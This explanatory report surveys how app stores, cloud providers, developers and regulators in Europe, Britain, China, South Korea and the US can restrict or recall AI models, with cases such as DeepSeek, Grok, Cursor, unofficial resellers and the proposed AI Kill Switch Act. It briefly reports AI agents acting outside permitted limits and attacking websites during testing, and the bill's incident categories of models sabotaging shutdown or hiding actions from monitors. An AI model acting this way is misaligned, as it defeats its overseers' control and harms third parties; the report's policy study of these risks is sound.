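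Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The order went further than the app's removal because it also covered people who used the website or had already installed the app, but it relied on compliance by a company that denied the Garante's authority.

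South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads while it brought the service into line with the country's Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek suspended them in both app stores on the evening of 15 February. The website stayed open and installed apps still worked, so the commission advised people not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days later, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

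The suspension did little to protect existing users. The commission found that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it stopped on 10 April, nearly eight weeks after downloads were suspended.

Berlin's data protection authority tried to restrict DeepSeek through the app stores. According to the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025), DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for personal data sent outside the EU. On 6 May the authority asked DeepSeek to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of such content.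 Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* lists the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen as joining the notice.

Apple and Google had to review the notice in good time, but an Article 16 notice is not an order, so they could decide for themselves whether to block the app. A platform that ignores a notice can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful reader could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Illegality is easy to see in a photo of child abuse but much harder to see in a data transfer whose legality depends on how much access the Chinese state can get to a company's files.

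heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out that regulators normally punish GDPR breaches with fines and that a block would be a novelty. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* worries that the approach turns Apple and Google into near-judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and fine in another. Both are fair objections. But a fine is hard to collect from a company in Hangzhou with no European office, whereas Apple and Google run their European stores through Irish subsidiaries. A binding order from a court or regulator, addressed to the stores, would answer the objection about near-judges and keep that advantage.

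DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its main models, so a German firm could run one on its own servers and send nothing to China. This gap in the restriction did no harm because the regulators objected to the service, not to the model's capabilities. The gap would have been serious if the model had been helping people make weapons.

### The demand to remove Grok

On 9 January 2026, while Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people, three Democratic US senators wrote to Apple and Google. They demanded that both companies immediately remove X and Grok from their app stores until Elon Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The letter had no legal force, and Apple and Google didn't immediately respond to questions about it (Reuters, *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app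 stores*, 2026).

Removing both apps would have been poorly targeted. People who already had the apps, or who opened X or Grok in a browser, could still have edited photos, while new users could not have installed a social network that most people use for other things. Removing only the Grok app would have kept X available to new users, but it would not have stopped the Grok account on X, which was producing thousands of these images an hour.

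The threat of removal may be more useful than removal itself, because a company that depends on phone users has a strong reason to fix a fault before the stores remove its app. X announced its ban on revealing edits five days after the senators' letter, but by then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and the British government was complaining, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

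### Cloud marketplaces

Unlike an app store, a cloud company that hosts a model can stop people who are already using it, because each of their requests goes through the company's servers and the company can refuse it.

Whether the cloud provider or the developer can act first depends on who runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS can block a customer or disable Claude without asking Anthropic. On Claude Platform on AWS, where the two companies share the work, either can cut a customer off.

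The company that discovers a danger may not be the one that can act on it fastest. If Anthropic finds a new way around Claude's safeguards, it can change its own service within minutes, but on Bedrock it has to explain the problem to AWS and wait. If a Bedrock customer starts attacking hospitals, AWS may see signs that Anthropic won't. A delay like the one before Fable 5 returned to the cloud platforms is harmless when access is being restored, but a similar delay in applying a restriction leaves some copies of the model unrestricted.

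A customer who subscribes to another company's model through AWS's marketplace accepts both AWS's standard customer agreement and that company's licence, and can lose access by breaking either. The AWS agreement lets AWS suspend an account immediately, on notice, if the customer's use creates a security risk or breaks the agreement.

Access to the most capable models can depend on a third condition, the developer's approval. For example, Anthropic requires Microsoft's cloud customers to be verified before it loosens Claude's cyber safeguards for them. Anthropic should therefore be able to withdraw its approval directly and leave a customer with the ordinary version of the model, while Microsoft keeps handling the account.

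The contractual duty that O'Brien and colleagues propose for partners would do little in an emergency without a deadline. A useful clause would name a person on duty at each company, give the cloud provider perhaps an hour to act, let it act before hearing from the customer, and require it to confirm the regions where it has applied the restriction.

Some researchers would give cloud providers a larger role. Ansari draws on work by Heim and colleagues, who think these companies could secure models, keep records, verify developers' claims and enforce rules. Privacy is an obstacle because checking how people use a model means looking at what they type.

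### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. It had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the site, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would supply no new models in the meantime.

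Cursor's users would get no new models, including the upcoming Astra, from the day of the notice, but they would keep the models they already used for another 76 days. Restricting new models first makes sense if the newest model is the most dangerous.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting another date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their answers, and that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams.

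Neither company has described the protections in any detail, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gained something valuable from the threat or simply changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, but this is unconfirmed.

If OpenAI had gone ahead, many Cursor users could still have reached its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that users could enter their own OpenAI API key to keep using chat and agents in the editor, but not autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's own programming extension. Most users might not have noticed the change, since Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, as The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026)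 reported.

Making users bring their own API keys helps a developer worried about misuse, because each user becomes a direct customer whom the developer can identify, limit or ban without affecting anyone else.

A notice period of 76 days is reasonable for a dispute about trust. In the earlier example of a model that gives dangerous medical advice 100 times an hour, the same period would allow 182,400 incidents. OpenAI could have revoked Cursor's key on any of those days, so the delay came from the contract and from OpenAI's wish to avoid disrupting developers. A contract with an intermediary therefore needs a separate emergency clause with a notice period of minutes.

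### Unofficial resellers

Unlike Cursor, which had a contract with OpenAI, many resellers have no contract with the developer. They buy or otherwise obtain access to a model, then resell it, often cheaply or to people in countries the developer doesn't serve. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) found that 50 AI services restrict redistribution in their terms, outright or under certain conditions.

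Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such resellers by searching the code published with research papers. Researchers had used them in 187 papers. Four of the resellers had closed by the time the study was written, and individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, so a regulator might not find anyone to serve with an order.

The team then tested whether three popular resellers supplied the models they advertised. It used a method called fingerprinting.

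1. The tester sends the reseller a fixed set of questions chosen because different models tend to answer them differently.
2. Software converts the answers into numbers and measures their distance from the answers of each model in a reference collection.
3. The closest model is the likely source. If it isn't the advertised one, the reseller fails.

The three resellers failed 11 of the 24 tests, which covered eight models at each. In three more tests, the name matched but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. To measure the method's error rate, the researchers set up their own honest and dishonest services, and the method wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm, if real resellers behave like the six services in the trial.

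The failures are better evidence that the model was different than of which model replaced it. Two resellers' "GPT-5" came closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but the distances were 21 and 24, compared with 13 for the real GPT-5, so the true source could easily be a model missing from the collection. Four of the 11 swaps pointed to a newer or larger model than the customer had asked for, so not all of them were downgrades.

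Passing the test doesn't guarantee normal answers either. All three resellers seemed to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84 per cent through Google. The researchers couldn't establish why.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The researchers chose factual questions that the real model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. They then compared each reseller's score with the official service's score, measured at the same time.

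| Resellers | Tested | Differed from the official model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper than the developer | 10 | 7 |
| Same price or higher | 10 | 2 |

With so few resellers tested, chance could explain the gap between the two groups (p = 0.07). The method can't identify which model ran, because altered instructions or settings could also lower a score. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results changed, so one clean result is weak evidence of what a reseller will provide a month later.

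Four resellers also returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools. None did so in the second round. The researchers never ran the calls, but an agent that runs tool calls automatically would have. A customer who disables a dangerous tool through a reseller should also block it in their own software.

These findings complicate the response to an incident in two ways. A developer may receive reports of harmful answers its model didn't produce, so it should look for the exchange in its own logs before restricting anything. After the developer withdraws a model, a reseller can keep selling something else under the same name, in which case the danger may be gone but clients won't know they have lost the model.

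Revoking one key may do little to stop a reseller that supplies the real model. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, 11 had built their services on free software that manages keys, routes requests and retries them automatically, so a reseller with 50 keys could lose one with little disruption. To find the keys, the developer could buy access as an ordinary client, send a phrase that nobody else would type, and search its logs for the account that delivered it. Repeating this would expose the keys one at a time. If the phrase never turns up, the reseller is either selling a different model or getting the real one through a cloud whose logs the developer can't read.

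## What regulators in Europe and Asia can order

The Berlin authority's notice about DeepSeek left Apple and Google to decide whether to act, but some regulators can give orders directly to developers. The European Union (EU) has the broadest power of this kind over AI models, but apparently has not used it yet. Data protection authorities have older powers, and the Italian authority got ChatGPT taken offline in Italy within about a day.

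### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text, it may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

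- steps to comply with the basic duties of all such developers, such as documenting the model
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models)
- action to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"

Read literally, the evaluation requirement applies only to mitigation measures, so the Commission would have to evaluate a model before requesting a new safeguard classifier but not before requesting a recall. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still ask why a milder measure wouldn't have worked.

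The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it means returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, Anthropic could comply with a recall of Claude by refusing requests from the EU. It could set up most of that block in an evening, while the nationality checks that the American order called for would take longer.

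A restriction could be much narrower than a recall. Cornelißen (2026) suggests in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Europeans might lose access to only certain versions or functions of a model.

The Commission only "requests" these measures, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access to a model, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent.

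### How the Commission can reach that point

The Commission would normally take several smaller steps first.

1. **Informal talks.** The AI Office holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission describes these as its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers where they aren't sufficient.
2. **Information requests.** The AI Office can formally demand documents and answers, and the Commission can fine a developer for misleading ones.
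3. **Evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
4. **Structured dialogue.** Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may give the developer a chance to offer its own commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

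Christoph compares the last step to EU competition cases, in which companies often avoid a finding that they broke the law by promising to change their behaviour. The process could produce a narrow restriction quickly if the developer cooperates. A developer that wanted to delay could spend weeks negotiating, but the AI Office doesn't have to offer a dialogue.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask a developer to give evaluators access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the tests and might prepare the model for them.

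In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning evidence that the developer appears to have broken the Act. This power therefore wouldn't cover a very dangerous model whose developer seemed to have followed every rule.

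A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither Article 92 nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. Article 101 provides for fines when a developer ignores an Article 93 measure, but it doesn't mention interim measures either. But the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 1980 that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases, so a court might accept a similar power here.

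Nobody knows how quickly the Commission would use this route, but a 2026 competition case gives a rough comparison. Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp starting 15 January, and the Commission sent formal objections on 6 March. About three months later, it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*, 2026). The AI Act regulation doesn't require formal objections before an interim order, so an order within a few days seems possible if the Commission already has the evidence. A fine would take longer, because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

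### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, outside testing, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

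On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission hadn't previously raised the possibility of a recall in public over specific incidents. The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

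Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was an overstatement. The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. His claim was fair for general-purpose models, whose rules the Commission could already enforce.

On 6 November the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but that her officials had learnt of some cases from the press. In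 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had reported that the Commission was investigating both companies, a description that may overstate what had happened.

By early December the Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* summarised the letter on 24 November (Uuk, 2026).

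The Commission has practical reasons for moving slowly. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the AI Office has about 125 staff and that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. An order against an American company could also worsen a political dispute with Washington, where President Trump opposes regulating the industry.

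Whether the Act covers the best-known incidents is also disputed, because they happened while companies were testing their models. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development. Regnier says the Commission can enforce it from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

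Even if Regnier is right, withdrawing a model from the market does little when the model isn't on the market. Mitigation measures, such as stronger barriers around the test environment, would address that danger much better, but Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can request them.

### Apps and other AI systems

The Act treats the Lisbon traveller's app as an AI system, separate from the model it runs on. If the app itself became dangerous, a national authority could act under Article 79 without restricting Claude for anyone else.

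The authority would first evaluate the app. If it found a breach of the Act, it would require the company to correct the fault, withdraw the app or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority chose. If the company did nothing, the authority could ban or restrict the app in its own country, then notify the Commission and the other member states. Any of them could object, so a national ban might become a dispute between governments.

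The AI Office, not a national authority, supervises systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, which seem to include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq explains.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban is a far stronger basis for acting against a system like Grok's image editor than the Commission had in January.

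At that time the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's images under the Digital Services Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) cites this as an example of the Commission using another law to examine generative AI. The Digital Services Act allows interim measures and fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, but it applies to X as a platform and doesn't regulate every copy of the underlying model. The Dutch charity's lawsuit led to a court ban before the end of March, so a private claim can sometimes restrict a model sooner than a large investigation.

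### Bans under data protection law

National data protection authorities can also stop a chatbot without judging whether its model is dangerous. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", but they have to show a problem with personal data, such as a company collecting it without a legal basis. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so a ban on processing users' data can amount to a shutdown in that country.

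Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in 2023. Its president issued an urgent order on 30 March, before the full board had voted, and OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. In April it listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

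The order was quick, but it addressed some of the Garante's objections better than others. Blocking users in Italy kept children there off the service. It didn't remove what the model had already learnt about Italians, and people in other countries could still ask about them. The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek in January 2025, but the company cooperated less.

Italy could act alone against OpenAI because the company had no European headquarters at the time. When a company has one, the authority in the country where it is located normally leads. Authorities elsewhere can still take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads on many of the largest technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and X, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*.

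In August 2024 the Irish commission went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* reported that the commission sought an order to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" the processing. Despite that headline, X stopped before the court ordered anything. Within days it gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise, to stop training Grok on the personal data from Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) described the commission's court action as the first of its kind by any lead authority.

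X later agreed to make the limit permanent, and the commission ended the case. The undertaking had stopped some training but had not settled what X could lawfully do with Europeans' posts. In April 2025 the commission opened another inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*.

The commission's latest intervention, in November 2026, did not involve a court. In late October, an AI agent called Grok Bot had begun collecting other people's data to train X's models. If someone sent holiday photos to a friend who used the agent, for example, the photos could end up in the training data without the sender's knowledge. The commission asked X to stop collecting the data, and X confirmed that it had, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X model training on data from AI agent*.

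A request like that can take effect within weeks because the regulator doesn't have to prove its case. It also depends on the company's word, and outsiders can't easily check that a company has stopped training on particular data. The commission objected only to the training, so people could keep using the agent.

### Court orders in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom fine a service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom needs a court order to cut a service off. The court can issue a service restriction order, which requires other companies to stop providing the service with support such as payments or advertising. If that isn't enough to prevent significant harm, the court can issue an access restriction order, which can require internet providers or app stores to block the service.

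Ofcom must normally show that the service has broken its duties and that the harm justifies the order. It can ask for an interim order if a breach is likely and the danger is too serious to wait for a full investigation. Getting an interim order might take days or weeks, depending mostly on how well Ofcom has prepared its evidence.

Both kinds of order restrict more than necessary when the fault lies in one feature. Blocking X to stop Grok from editing photos would also have blocked the rest of the site. Like X's own location-based blocks, the orders also wouldn't stop users elsewhere from editing photos of people in Britain.

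Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January 2026. X announced its ban on revealing edits two days later, and Ofcom kept the investigation open. No British court ordered any of the restrictions that X and xAI introduced that month.

The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, also had a gap. It mainly covered search engines and services where users share content with each other, with separate rules for pornography. The Act covered Grok's public replies on X, but it might not have covered a chatbot that doesn't search the web and gives one person instructions for making a weapon.

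### China's rules for developers and their users

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to restrict users they find using the service for illegal activity. Article 14 lists warnings, limits on functions, suspension and termination as possible steps, and requires the developer to keep records and report the case to the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily take much the same steps, but they mostly decide for themselves which cases to report.

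The same article requires a developer to stop generating and transmitting illegal content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it. A draft published in April 2023 gave developers three months to prevent the same content from appearing again. The final version has no such deadline, perhaps because retraining can't guarantee that result.

Regulators can also warn the developer and order corrections under Article 21. If the developer refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Other laws on cybersecurity and personal data carry heavier penalties. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China arrange technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

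A Chinese regulator doesn't need a court's permission for any of this, so an order could probably take effect within hours. The regulator may not need to issue one, since ByteDance and Alibaba removed their custom companions by the day the new rules took effect. The drawback is that illegal content in China includes political speech that other countries protect, so a regulator can use the same power to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make explosives or from discussing a banned book.

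### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks, and must have a system for responding to safety incidents. The Act also sets duties for labelling AI-generated content and managing AI in high-impact areas such as medical care.

If the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a breach, it can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. If it confirms the breach, Article 40 lets the minister order the company to stop or correct it. Because the order is aimed at the breach, the minister may not be able to suspend an entire model when stopping one feature would be enough. The power would also be hard to use against a developer that had complied with the Act but whose model was still dangerous.

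The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. That is too little to matter to OpenAI, although a company with Korean customers and staff would have other reasons to obey. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, and planned to limit investigations in that time to exceptional cases, such as deaths. South Korea's data protection commission may therefore be the quicker route for now. In 2025, it got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads just by recommending it.

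### The powers compared

The times below are estimates for an urgent case, counted from when the authority has enough evidence to act.

| Power | Who decides | Strongest measure | Shortest realistic time | Use on AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | European Commission | Recall | Days or weeks for an interim order, months otherwise | Information requests |
| EU AI Act, systems | National authority or AI Office | Recall | Days or weeks | No prominent case |
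| EU Digital Services Act | European Commission | Interim measures against a platform | Weeks | Formal investigation of X over Grok |
| GDPR | National data protection authority | Ban on processing personal data | One or two days | Orders against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Court, at Ofcom's request | Blocking by internet providers and app stores | Days or weeks | Investigation of X over Grok |
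| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension, or blocking of foreign services | Hours | Developers must restrict users who break the law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | Order to stop or correct a breach | Weeks | Grace period for fines |

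## What American authorities can order

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's power to recall a model. To restrict one, American officials have to rely on export, consumer protection or unfair competition laws, and they usually need a court's help. Around the start of June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that no federal agency had "clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Within about two weeks, the Commerce Department intervened with its export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although lawyers still disagree about whether it had the authority.

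### Federal powers already in force

An export-control letter is the fastest existing way to restrict a model. The one in June took effect within hours. But it covers only exports, so it works much better against a danger from foreign users than against a fault in the model itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take a model away from its owner, as its deletion orders show, but such cases move far too slowly for an emergency. To act faster, the FTC can ask a federal court for a temporary order if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the FTC enforces.

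The FTC would have to show that the company's conduct was unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A model that gives dangerous medical advice might meet that test, and if the developer had advertised it as safe for patients, the FTC could also call it deceptive. The FTC would have a harder case if a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, because the developer may not have deceived anyone and the model's benefits to everyone else would count in the developer's favour.

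Other plaintiffs can ask for injunctions too. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable, but the order normally expires within 14 days. To get a longer preliminary injunction, the plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the injunction is fair to both sides and in the public interest.

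A court could issue an injunction ordering a developer to disable one tool and leave the rest of its model running, since judges are supposed to restrict a defendant no more than the plaintiff's protection requires. The injunction also binds people who know about it and are actively working with the defendant. That might include a cloud company that hosts the model, though a careful lawyer would still name the company in the lawsuit. The main obstacle is that a judge can't act just because a model is dangerous; somebody has to bring a legal claim and evidence to support it.

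California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such a claim in November 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that he sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Liability for past attacks might make OpenAI more careful, but it wouldn't restrict any agent still running. To restrict those agents, Bonta would need an injunction, which California's unfair competition law lets him request.

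### What remains voluntary

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a system in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this system to require licences or approval for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid the groundwork for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Even a mandatory version would mostly help before release and wouldn't establish what to do about a model that millions of people already use.

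The system may be less voluntary in practice. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and after what happened to Fable, a developer might well hand over a model it could legally withhold.

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the accord, an auditor who found a dangerous fault could report it to the company, but the company would decide whether to restrict the model.

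### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict its model. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

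The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company also earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could leave out the newest models, such as Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could fix this by rule, because the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions.

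The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring them to be able to slow the model, disable a capability or move customers to an earlier version. The Secretary could therefore order a developer to switch off one tool, and the developer might not have built a way to do it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* goes further than the Act's text when it lists reducing a model's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities companies would have to maintain.

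The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. A newly discovered bypass like the one in Fable, however dangerous, would not count until something had gone wrong.

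The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that agents attacked business and government websites that year while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers those attacks. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an attack on a stranger's website happens outside one. Congress could avoid this dispute by limiting the exclusion to effects inside the test environment.

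The procedure is better than the one behind the June letter. A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, visiting if necessary. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the Secretary would be the first to review the Secretary's own order, which would stay in force during that review.

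Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford to pay that for a while. A court order would be harder to ignore, and the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek one.

### Its chances, and a rival bill

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, has also called for a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu wanted the bill passed before the new Congress takes office on 3 January, but it was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. If Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

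Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

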